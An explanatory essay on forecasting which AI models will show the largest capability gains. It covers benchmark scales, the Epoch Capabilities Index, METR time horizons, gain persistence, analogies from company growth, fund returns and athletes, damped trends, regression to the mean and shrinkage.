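# Forecasting which trained systems will show large capability gains from earlier performance

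## What is being forecast, and from what

Forecasting capability gains means using the past test results of trained AI systems to estimate which of them, or their successors, will improve most by the next measurement. For example, a forecaster might have last year's scores for thirty AI models and need to name the five that will gain most this year. Developers face a version of this problem when they choose which partly trained model to give more computing power, and outside evaluators face it when they decide which abilities to start testing for.

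Predicting which models will improve most is easily confused with predicting which will score highest. The two differ because a model can hold first place for years while hardly improving, and one near the bottom can improve enormously and still rank near the bottom. A method that is good at picking future leaders might therefore be useless for picking future gainers, and someone who reports only its success with leaders can give the impression that it also predicts gains.

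### Four things that "system" can mean

Most of these systems are large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan (2026), lists solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful assistant as examples of what models learn at this stage. A training run is one execution of a training procedure. Its seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order of the data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through.

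When people say a system has improved, they mostly mean successive models from one developer. The earlier score comes from GPT-4, for example, and the later one from GPT-5. Strictly speaking, no single system has improved, because the developer trained a different model with more computing power, new data and new methods. Forecasting the gain therefore partly means forecasting the developer's budget and plans. There are also few past cases to learn from, since even a busy company has only a few dozen releases.

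A forecaster can instead hold the model family fixed and vary the tasks. Each data point is then a task, such as contract law, organic chemistry or debugging, and the forecaster predicts which tasks the next release will improve on most. This gives far more data points, but they are less informative than their number suggests, because a single new model changes the scores on all the tasks at once.

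A developer choosing among competing training runs might start twenty with different settings, data mixtures or seeds, compare their checkpoints after a tenth of the planned computing, and continue only the best few. Here the earlier and later scores come from the same model at two points in training, under conditions the developer controls. But the abandoned runs never get a later score, so the developer cannot tell from the surviving records how many of them would have made large gains later.

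Finally, one can forecast how much a base model will gain from further training, such as reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, treats this training as eliciting capabilities already latent in the pretrained model. His example is GPT-4, which could make productive use of written-out reasoning steps. That motivated OpenAI to train for the ability directly, which led to the modern reasoning models. If this view is right, the size of the gain depends on latent capabilities that the base model's ordinary test scores may not reveal.

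Evidence about one of these cases is often weak evidence about another. For example, if the early leaders among twenty training runs nearly always stay ahead, a developer can use early results to decide which runs to keep, but an outsider learns very little about whether the developer's next release will improve more than a rival's.

### Gains, and the scale they are on

The scores mostly come from benchmarks, each a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford text, criticises designers for often building benchmarks without formal notions of validity or reliability. It also points out that average accuracy on a dataset is weak evidence of how a model's abilities generalise beyond the test. A benchmark gain is a change in score on one particular test, and showing that it reflects any broader change requires separate evidence.

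The earlier score is the measured performance the forecaster works from. The gain is the later score minus the earlier score, on a stated scale. A gain is large if it exceeds a threshold that the forecaster fixed before seeing the later score. If the forecaster could choose the threshold afterwards, almost any list of picks could be made to look good. The forecast should also state the period, because predicting a gain over three months is different from predicting one over two years.

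Here are five invented systems, scored twice on the same benchmark:

| System | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 96% | 6 | 0.98 |
| B | 70% | 80% | 10 | 0.54 |
| C | 45% | 65% | 20 | 0.82 |
| D | 20% | 32% | 12 | 0.63 |
| E | 2% | 10% | 8 | 1.69 |

The systems rank in the same order in both periods, so copying the earlier ranking would have forecast the later one exactly. Level persistence, the correlation between scores in one period and scores in the next, is 0.99. The correlation between earlier scores and point gains in this table is only about −0.2, and A, the top-ranked system, gained the fewest points.

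Percentage points are an awkward scale because they run out. System A had only ten points of headroom (the distance between its present score and the highest score it could reach), so it could never have matched C's twenty. Log-odds has no floor or ceiling. For a success rate $p$ it is

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which puts 50% at 0, 73% at 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. A gain on this scale is the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of success multiply. System E goes from 1 success per 49 failures to 1 per 9, a factor of 5.4, and the logarithm of 5.4 is 1.69.

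The systems rank C, D, B, E, A by gain in points, but E, A, C, D, B by gain in log-odds. Only C is a large gainer with a threshold of 15 points, and only E and A are with a threshold of 0.9 log-odds, so two forecasters could name entirely different systems and both claim success.

Which scale is better depends on the purpose. A firm that wants software to run unattended might care most about A, whose failures fell from ten in a hundred to four, while somebody counting solved problems would care about C. Log-odds also has some practical drawbacks. On a test of 100 questions, going from one right answer to two is a gain of 0.70, whereas going from 50 to 51 is a gain of 0.04, so one lucky answer at the bottom of the scale can look like a large gain. Log-odds are also undefined for scores of exactly 0% or 100%. And the bottom of the scale is not always zero, since random guessing on a test with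 four options earns 25%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. A sensible fix is to rescale first, so that guessing counts as zero and a raw 40% becomes 20%.

Rescaling scores doesn't help when a system's ability falls outside the range a test can measure. A bad model and an extremely bad model both score 0%, as Ho and colleagues put it. The same problem occurs at the top of the range. A system could improve from extremely bad to bad, which might be a big improvement, without any change in its score.

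### Pretraining loss

Because models pass through the useful range of any one benchmark quickly, comparisons over several years need a measure with more room. Pretraining loss is the oldest such measure. It says how badly a base model predicts held-out text, i.e. text that the developer kept out of the training data. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

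where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, so a gain is a fall in $L$. Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity, since perplexity is $e^L$. OpenAI puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on text from the company's own codebase. With natural logarithms, that means the typical probability (the geometric mean) on the correct next token rose from about 37% to about 40%.

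Loss appeals to forecasters because they can predict it for a planned training run using a scaling law, which is a formula fitted to runs of different sizes. The podcast CoRecursive summarises a scaling law that Kaplan and others published in 2020. In it, loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and number of parameters (the model's adjustable values). This means that each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by the same proportion.

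Loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's loss, even though it drastically increases capability. A forecast of what reinforcement learning will add to a base model can use loss as the earlier score, but not to measure the gain.

Loss also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. An equal fall in loss removes a larger share of the avoidable loss, the part above the floor, when a model is closer to the floor. The floor's height therefore affects which gains look large, but nobody knows what it is. Suppose loss falls by 0.08 twice, from 0.99 to 0.91 and then to 0.83. With a hypothetical floor of 0.5, the two falls would remove 16% and then 20% of the remaining avoidable loss. With a hypothetical floor of 0.7, they would remove 28% and then 38%.

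Comparing developers is harder still, because they test on different text and use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives the model fewer but harder guesses. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes how Microsoft avoided these problems for one model, MAI-2 Base, by using OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test text. The more general remedy is to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the number of bytes in the raw text, so that the unit doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

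### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) starts from benchmark scores instead. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*) into one number per model. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is then

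$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Taking log-odds of both sides leaves just $\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$. In other words ECI is a log-odds scale at heart, and a gain of $\Delta C$ points should raise a model's log-odds on benchmark $b$ by $\alpha_b\,\Delta C$.

A benchmark's slope strongly affects how large a given capability gain looks. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145: WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21. A move from ECI 140 to ECI 150 should raise a model's score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone watching only ARC-AGI would therefore report a much larger gain than someone watching only WeirdML.

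Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using only the scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have results on both sets of benchmarks. To exclude models that score near the floor or ceiling on most of their tests, Epoch AI requires each model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

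In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian fit, which yields a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparison between models as the reasons. Forecasters of gains need direct comparison because they can't read the uncertainty in the difference between two models off their separate intervals. The larger simplification, as Ho and colleagues admit, is using a single number for capability, so a model that improves greatly at one narrow skill may barely move on ECI.

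### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, though for some tasks it relies on estimates. Each model then attempts each task several times.

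METR (2026) gives the curve that turns these attempts into a horizon. For a task of length $t$, the chance of success is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes if $\beta$ were 1, and of only seven and a half minutes if $\beta$ were 0.5. Two models can therefore tie on one horizon and be far apart on the other.

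A model's 50% horizon, which is better known than its 80% horizon, could also fall when the model becomes more reliable. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve was steeper without the failures on easy tasks. The 80% horizon nearly doubled.

Whether to count gains in hours or in ratios is the percentage-point problem again, in a worse form. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists rounded 50% horizons for a series of leading models:

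| Step | Horizon before and after | Gain in time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 8 |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 36 minutes | 10 |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 2 hours 20 minutes | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 9 hours | 4 |

The last step is the largest gain in hours but the smallest as a ratio. METR's curve is a reason to compare ratios, because doubling $h$ adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on every task, whatever its length. The steps also took unequal times (21 months from GPT-4 to o1, six from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6), so ranking them by monthly rate would give a different order again. The 12-hour estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

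Published ECI scores and time horizons are both subject to revision. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI refits ECI as new results arrive, which can change the scores of old models too. Subtracting a score published under one version from a score published under the next therefore mixes the gain with the revision. The clean procedure is to forecast from the scores available at the time, keep a copy of them, and later compute the gain from two scores in the same version.

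## Whether high scores and fast gains persist

Checking whether high scorers stayed high takes scores from two dates, but checking whether fast improvers kept improving fast takes scores from three, because each gain is the difference between two scores. Gain persistence is the correlation between gains in one period and gains in the next. Forecasters who use past gains to pick future gainers are assuming that this correlation is well above zero. Level persistence, the correlation between scores at two dates, can be nearly perfect even when gain persistence is zero.

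### Growth, noise and the score in the middle

Suppose each unit (a company, an athlete or a family of AI models) starts at its own true level $a$ and improves by its own amount $b$ every period. Each measured score also contains an error $e$, which takes a fresh value at every test and is independent of everything else. Three successive scores are then

$$S_0 = a + e_0,\qquad S_1 = a + b + e_1,\qquad S_2 = a + 2b + e_2$$

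and the two gains are

$$G_1 = b + e_1 - e_0,\qquad G_2 = b + e_2 - e_1$$

Let $\operatorname{Var} b$ be the variance of the growth rates across units (their average squared distance from the mean) and $\operatorname{Var} e$ the variance of the errors. Each gain contains one growth rate and two errors, so its variance is $\operatorname{Var} b + 2\operatorname{Var} e$. Both gains contain $b$, which pulls them together. But both also contain $e_1$, with opposite signs, which pushes them apart. Their covariance is therefore $\operatorname{Var} b - \operatorname{Var} e$, and

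$$\operatorname{corr}(G_1,G_2)=\frac{\operatorname{Var} b-\operatorname{Var} e}{\operatorname{Var} b+2\operatorname{Var} e}$$

If all units grow at the same rate, $\operatorname{Var} b$ is zero and the correlation between successive measured gains is −0.5. Picking last period's biggest gainers would then be worse than picking at random. For example, if a system's true level goes from 40 to 50 to 60 but luck raises its middle score by 4 points, its measured gains are 14 and then 6, because the extra 4 points are added to the first gain and subtracted from the second.

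The correlation is exactly 0 when $\operatorname{Var} b$ equals $\operatorname{Var} e$, even though some units consistently grow faster than others. It rises to 0.5 when $\operatorname{Var} b$ is four times $\operatorname{Var} e$, which makes past gains useful for predicting later ones.

The starting level $a$ cancels out of both gains, so level persistence can be high even when gain persistence is low. Suppose true levels have a standard deviation of 20 points across units, while growth rates and errors each have a standard deviation of 3 points. Gain persistence is then 0, but level persistence is about 0.97 because the differences in level are much larger than those in growth or error.

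That zero arises partly because the two gains share the middle test. With a fourth score, the first and third gains have no test in common, and their correlation is $\operatorname{Var} b/(\operatorname{Var} b+2\operatorname{Var} e)$, which is 0, 0.33 and 0.67 in the three cases. Doubling the time between tests also helps, because it multiplies $\operatorname{Var} b$ by four and does not change the errors. A correlation of 0 between successive gains then becomes 0.5. Both methods assume that systems that gain quickly keep doing so over the longer period, which may be false.

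Luck can also have lasting effects. If a company wins a big customer by chance and keeps it, the windfall adds to one year's gain without reducing the next year's. If all luck is lasting and growth rates are constant, gain persistence can't fall below zero. A correlation near −0.5 therefore points to temporary errors, but a correlation near 0 is ambiguous. It may mean that no unit has a lasting advantage in growth, or that some do and temporary errors hide it.

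### Company growth

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers US-listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. It measures gains as yearly growth per share in sales, operating income before depreciation, and income before extraordinary items (roughly what investors mean by earnings).

A company whose earnings recover from almost nothing can show yearly growth of several hundred percent, and in an average year 29% of the companies had negative earnings, which leave the growth rate undefined. Chan and colleagues therefore used a test that depends little on the size of the rates: they counted runs of consecutive years in which a company grew faster than that year's median. If each year were an independent coin toss, 3.1% of companies would beat the median five years in a row.

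They also sorted companies by average growth rank over the previous three years and checked what share of the fastest and slowest quarters beat the median in the following year. Chance would give 50% for both.

| Measure | Beat the median five years running | Fastest quarter: beat it next year | Slowest quarter: beat it next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 58.9% | 35.2% |
| Operating income | 3.6% | 49.0% | 61.8% |
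| Earnings | 3.0% | 46.4% | 68.1% |

Sales growth clearly persisted. Earnings growth did not, and companies with a poor record of earnings growth were much more likely to beat the median next year than companies with an excellent one. Relaxing the definition made little difference. For instance, 4.8% of companies beat the median for earnings growth in eight years out of ten, against 4.4% by chance. (Beating it every year is a harsh standard. Microsoft missed by a hair in 1994.)

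Temporary errors would produce a rebound like the one among slow growers. One unusually bad year lowers the growth leading into it and raises the growth coming out of it, so the bad year corresponds to $e_1$. But some of the rebound probably comes from survivorship bias. A struggling company that goes under has no growth rate the next year, so only the survivors are counted. Chan and colleagues warn that this bias is especially serious for companies with poor records. They tried to estimate its general size by comparing companies that lasted at least ten years with companies that lasted five but disappeared before the tenth. Five-year runs in earnings growth were more common among the long-lived companies (3.4%) than among the others (2.3%). The difference is real but too small to support the idea that earnings growth persists.

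Chan and colleagues attribute the contrast between sales and earnings to competition. A company can keep its sales growing by cutting prices, opening stores or offering easy credit, but this shrinks its margins, and high profits attract rivals. Even if that explanation is wrong, sales growth persisted and earnings growth did not in the same companies over the same decades, so persistence on one measure of progress is poor evidence of persistence on another.

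### Fund returns

Mutual funds pool investors' money, and their managers choose what to buy. A fund's yearly return is a gain if the score is the value of the money invested, but a level if the score is the return itself. Under the first reading, persistent returns are persistent gains. The studies below do not test whether managers get better at investing under either reading, because that would require comparing changes in returns. Unlike a lucky test score, a lucky rise in a share price need not reverse the next year, so the natural benchmark for "no persistence" is a correlation of 0 rather than −0.5.

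Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, collected data on 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed by the end. On 1 January of each year, Carhart sorted the funds into tenths by their return over the previous year and tracked each tenth for the next twelve months. The best tenth had beaten the worst by 24 percentage points in the year used for sorting. In the following year it beat the worst by about 8 points, a third of the earlier gap but still a large difference for an investor.

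Most of the remaining 8 points had little to do with skill. Almost half of the gap came from momentum, the tendency of shares that rise strongly in one year to keep outperforming for another year or so. Some funds happened to be holding those shares. Differences in the size and type of companies held, together with fees and trading costs, explained much of the rest. The unexplained part was mostly the poor performance of the very worst funds. In terms of the model, funds did have lasting differences in $b$, partly because high costs reduced some funds' returns every year.

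Choi and Zhao (2021), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, reproduced Carhart's findings for the original three decades but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018, so the pattern was no use to anyone who read about it in 1997 and invested accordingly. Persistence had already been weakening late in the original period. Choi and Zhao attribute its disappearance to two changes: the investment styles that had done well earned lower returns, and past winners became worse at choosing styles and performed worse within them.

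*U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, has more recent figures, which run to the end of 2025. Of the large-company funds that ranked in the top half in 2021, only 4.5% stayed there in every one of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. Of the funds that ranked in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both of the next two years, compared with 25% expected by chance. Whether persistence appears to be above or below chance therefore depends on the period chosen.

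The results for the years in between reconcile the two figures. Of the 2021 winners, 59% were still in the top half after 2022, but only 7% after 2023. The likely reason for so large a drop in one year is that funds with similar holdings win and lose together, so 334 funds provide far fewer than 334 independent tests. Results over longer periods also swing. Among large-company funds in the bottom quartile for 2020–2022, 49% reached the top quartile for 2023–2025, compared with 6% of those that had been in the top quartile. Across the five-year periods ending in 2020 and 2025, the order was reversed, with 14% of the top quartile staying there and 6% of the bottom quartile reaching it.

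Ganti and colleagues treat the five-year result as a sign that outperformance is mostly luck. They may well be right, but Choi and Zhao's 25 years of data are much better evidence for this than one period in which a large group of similar funds did badly in 2023. Scores on AI tasks also tend to move together, so results from a single period call for the same caution.

### Young and adult top performers

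Research on exceptional people mostly measures their level of performance rather than how fast they improve. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, chess and music. It reports that 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and that 72% of senior internationals had never been junior internationals. Nearly 90% of the athletes in either group belonged to only one, and the same was true of chess players who ranked in the world's top ten either under 14 or as adults.

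Early performance is still useful for forecasting. Güllich and colleagues also report, from samples totalling 1.8 million athletes, that junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other athletes of becoming senior internationals. Most senior internationals can still come from the other group because it is so much larger. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes compete internationally. If 18% of those 1,000 become senior internationals, that makes 180 people. If 0.5% of the other 99,000 do, that makes 495.

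The correlation is low in the samples researchers have studied. *Quantifying the Extent to Which Junior Performance Predicts Senior Performance* (Barth, Güllich and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 estimates from 13,392 athletes and found a correlation of 0.15 between junior and senior performance. For the oldest juniors, mostly aged 17 to 19, it was 0.22. For the youngest, mostly 11 to 13, it was −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. So level persistence is not always high. It falls as the gap between measurements grows. Children of 12 also differ in how early they reach puberty, which affects their results at 12 but not at 25. Level persistence also falls when everybody in the sample is already good. All the studies had senior athletes at national or international level, and even the widest went no lower than regional competition. Within that range, Barth and colleagues found no reliable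 difference between wide and narrow samples, but none came close to covering the whole population of young athletes.

The most disputed finding, reported by Güllich and colleagues, is that the best elite adults had performed worse when young than those just below them. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three over the past decade peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth. At age 14 they had been 62 points behind, so they gained 110 points more in between. World-class athletes and Nobel laureates also progressed more gradually in their early years than the people just below them. A reader could conclude that slow early progress predicts large later gains.

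Critics attribute this pattern to selection. Michel Nivard, in a reply quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population, and that looking only at the elite is enough to reverse the correlation. An elite sample includes people who started poorly only if they improved a lot afterwards. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports his argument with simulations and with data from chess and athletics, in which early predictors weaken or reverse depending on who is in the sample and how narrowly one defines the elite.

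Güllich and colleagues anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that neither restricted range nor regression to the mean would produce a *negative* relationship, or predictors that point in opposite directions for juniors and world-class adults. In the simplest case, where early and adult scores follow a joint normal distribution and researchers select on the adult score alone, the correlation does keep its sign, although it shrinks. It can reverse only if selection also depends on early performance (for example, because strong juniors get funding and places that keep them in the sport), or if the relationship is more complicated, as when there are several routes to the top. Because both seem plausible in sport, and the chess comparison involves only 24 players, it is unclear how much of the reversal is real.

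A forecaster can mostly ignore this dispute. Nobody choosing among 14-year-olds knows which of them will end up in the world's top ten, so a pattern that holds only within that group can't guide the choice. To predict who will reach a high level, a forecaster should compare all the young players, and among them the strong ones have far better odds. Predicting who will gain most would require data on the gains of all the young players, including those who gave up, which records of eventual champions don't contain.

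### Forecasting with a trend that fades

If gains carry over only in part, it is a mistake to forecast that the latest gain will repeat forever, and usually also a mistake to forecast no gain at all. Damped-trend forecasting is a compromise that Gardner and McKenzie (1985) proposed in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. It needs an estimate $s$ of the current level, an estimate $g$ of the current gain per period, and a damping factor $\phi$ between 0 and 1. The forecast for $h$ periods ahead is

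$$s + (\phi+\phi^2+\dots+\phi^h)\,g$$

The forecast is a straight line when $\phi=1$ and flat when $\phi=0$. Suppose a system has been gaining 10 points per period and $\phi$ is 0.8. The forecast gains for the next three periods are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, or 19.5 in total, where a straight line would give 30. The total never exceeds 40, however many periods are forecast. The method updates $s$ and $g$ with every new score but gives each update only partial weight, so one odd result doesn't change the forecast too much. In practice, forecasters choose the value of $\phi$ that would have worked best on past data.

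Gardner and McKenzie tested the damped trend on the 1,001 series, mostly business and economic, from an earlier forecasting competition. It improved accuracy, particularly at long horizons, where straight lines tended to overshoot, and it also held up in later competitions. The largest test of this kind, *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), compared methods on 100,000 series. The average percentage error was 12.7% for the damped trend, 13.1% for a method with no trend, and 13.8% for the undamped trend. Even repeating the last value with a seasonal adjustment did slightly better than the undamped trend, at 13.6%. The damped trend is simple and was hard to beat by much, though it was far from the best entry; the winner, a hybrid with a neural network, had an error of 11.4%.

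Applying the same $\phi$ to every system doesn't change their ranking by forecast gain, because every forecast gain shrinks by the same proportion. It can reduce the number of systems that clear the threshold for a large gain. For example, a system with a current trend of 10 points would clear a threshold of 9 on a straight-line forecast but miss it with $\phi=0.8$. Damping therefore helps prevent forecasting too many large gains, but it can't help identify which systems will gain most if past gains carry no information about that.

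Whether growth slows also depends on the scale used to measure it, so a forecast of slowing growth is incomplete unless it specifies the scale. Suppose a model family's time horizon has just doubled from 30 minutes to an hour, and a forecaster damps the trend in the logarithm of the horizon with $\phi=0.8$. The next three forecasts are about 1.7, 2.7 and 3.9 hours. Each step multiplies the horizon by less than the one before, but the gains in hours increase, from 0.7 to 1.0 to 1.2.

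### Whether this carries over to trained models

An obvious objection is that people and companies are too different from AI models for evidence like the earnings of American companies in the 1970s to be relevant. Athletes go through puberty, get injured and give up. Companies lose their profits to rivals. An AI model does none of these things, and its successor gets better because of what the developer changed.

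The objection is right about the numbers. There is no reason to expect AI models to have a level persistence of 0.15 because athletes do, or to show no gain persistence because earnings growth doesn't. Even among companies, the results for sales and earnings differed. There is also no particular reason to expect the damping factors that suit business series to suit benchmark scores.

The formula, however, applies to anything with steady growth rates and independent errors. It isn't specific to people or companies, so it also applies to AI models if those two assumptions hold for them.

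The errors are probably easier to reduce here than in company data, because a developer can rerun a test but a company can't repeat a year. Suppose $\operatorname{Var} b$ equals $\operatorname{Var} e$, so that gain persistence is 0. If all of the error comes from randomness in the model's answers, averaging four independent attempts at each test cuts the error variance to a quarter, and gain persistence rises to 0.5 without any change in the models. The near-zero correlation between successive gains on language-model tasks therefore doesn't necessarily show that every task improves at the same underlying rate. Repeating a test doesn't remove the effect of a lucky training seed, however, because every attempt uses the same trained model.

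Steady growth rates are a much more doubtful assumption. A developer might triple its computing budget for one release and then hold it flat for the next. Suppose growth rates are equally spread out in both periods, but a unit's rate in one period has only a correlation of $\rho$ with its rate in the next. The formula becomes

$$\operatorname{corr}(G_1,G_2)=\frac{\rho\operatorname{Var} b-\operatorname{Var} e}{\operatorname{Var} b+2\operatorname{Var} e}$$

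Suppose the variance of true gains, $\operatorname{Var} b$, is four times the variance of the measurement error in each score, $\operatorname{Var} e$. If the correlation $\rho$ between true gains in successive periods falls from 1 to 0.5, the correlation between measured gains falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Better testing could raise the measured correlation, but only as far as $\rho$.

The assumption also fails near the top of a percentage scale, where a large gain can leave too little room for another. A model that has just gained 30 points to reach 95% can gain at most 5 more. Switching to log-odds removes the ceiling, but raises $\operatorname{Var} e$ for systems near either end of the scale. Companies have a milder version of this problem. Chan and colleagues found that extremely high growth is less common among large companies than among companies in general.

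## Regression to the mean, and correcting scores for noise

A group picked for its extreme scores usually scores closer to the average when measured again. Francis Galton described this tendency, regression to the mean, in 1886 using the heights of English families. Parents who were both three inches taller than average for their sex had children who were, on average, only about two inches taller than average. Galton also found that unusually tall children had parents who were, on average, closer to average height than the children were, so regression didn't mean that people were becoming more alike.

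If scores have the same mean and the same spread in both periods, and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

$$\text{expected later score} = \text{mean} + r\,(\text{earlier score} - \text{mean})$$

where $r$ is level persistence. With a mean of 50 and $r=0.8$, a system that scored 70 should score about 66 next time, and a system that scored 30 should score about 34.

Level persistence falls below 1 partly because true levels change and partly because tests are noisy. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, accounts only for the noise. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and $r$ is 0.8, the correlation between the true levels is $0.8/0.9$, or about 0.89. Better tests could raise $r$ to at most about 0.89. Galton could measure heights almost perfectly, so nearly all of the regression in his data came from real differences between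 parents and children.

### Low scorers that seem to catch up

Regression to the mean creates a negative correlation between earlier scores and gains. Let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the earlier and later scores, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The covariance between the earlier score and the gain is $r\sigma^2-\sigma^2$, and the variance of the gain is $2(1-r)\sigma^2$. Therefore

$$\operatorname{corr}(S_0,\,S_1-S_0)=\frac{-(1-r)\,\sigma^2}{\sigma\cdot\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{2}}$$

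If scores on the two tests have equal variance and a correlation of $r=0.8$, the correlation between earlier score and gain is about −0.32, even if no system has changed. Systems that were unlucky on the first test tend to have low earlier scores and, because their bad luck doesn't repeat, positive gains.

Regression to the mean can easily mislead a forecaster who is looking for large gains. Suppose that measured scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, that their reliability is 0.8, and that no system's true level changes. The chance that a system's measured score rises by more than 10 points is then 16% if it first scored 20 points below average, 5% if it scored at the average, and 1% if it scored 20 points above. A forecaster who always picked the low-scoring systems would be right about three times as often as one who picked average systems, even though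 no system had improved.

The remedy is to test each system twice at the start, forecast from the first result, and measure the gain from the second. Luck in the first result then doesn't affect the measured gain, so if no system has really changed, the correlation between the first result and the gain is zero.

The American statistician Horace Secrist based a 1933 book on this error. He showed that the most and least profitable businesses drifted towards the average over time, and concluded that competition was producing mediocrity. But profit rates across all businesses were about as spread out at the end as at the start, so the businesses weren't converging.

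A change in the spread of scores can also reverse the sign of the correlation between earlier score and gain. If the standard deviation goes from $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$, the multiplier in the forecast becomes $r\sigma_1/\sigma_0$ instead of $r$. When $r$ is 0.9 and the standard deviation grows by half, the multiplier is 1.35 and the correlation is about +0.47. In that case the leaders tend to extend their lead, and picking high scorers is a good way to find large gainers.

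### Shrinkage in baseball

Shrinkage applies the same idea to the present score. If reliability is 0.8, the forecaster keeps 80% of each system's distance from the group average and treats the rest as luck. This is difficult because the forecaster must also estimate reliability from the data.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) contains the best-known demonstration. Efron and Morris took the batting averages (hits divided by official turns at bat) of 18 major-league players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season, and predicted each player's average over the rest of the season. The averages were about equally noisy because each was based on the same number of at-bats. They deliberately included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente, as a hard case for the method.

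They first converted the averages to a scale on which luck alone gives each player's score a variance of about 1. If all 18 players had been equally good, the squared distances from the group average would have added up to about 17. The actual total, $V$, was 19.0, barely more than luck would produce. Their formula for the share of each distance to keep was

$$1-\frac{k-3}{V}=1-\frac{15}{19.0}\approx 0.21$$

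where $k$ is the number of players. Four of the results were:

| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken forecast | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, total squared error fell from 17.56 with the raw averages to 5.01 with the shrunken ones. The shrunken forecast was closer for 15 of the 18 players, but not for Clemente. Shrinkage reduces the total error across a group, but it can make the forecast worse for a member who really is exceptional, which is a drawback when the goal is to spot exceptional cases.

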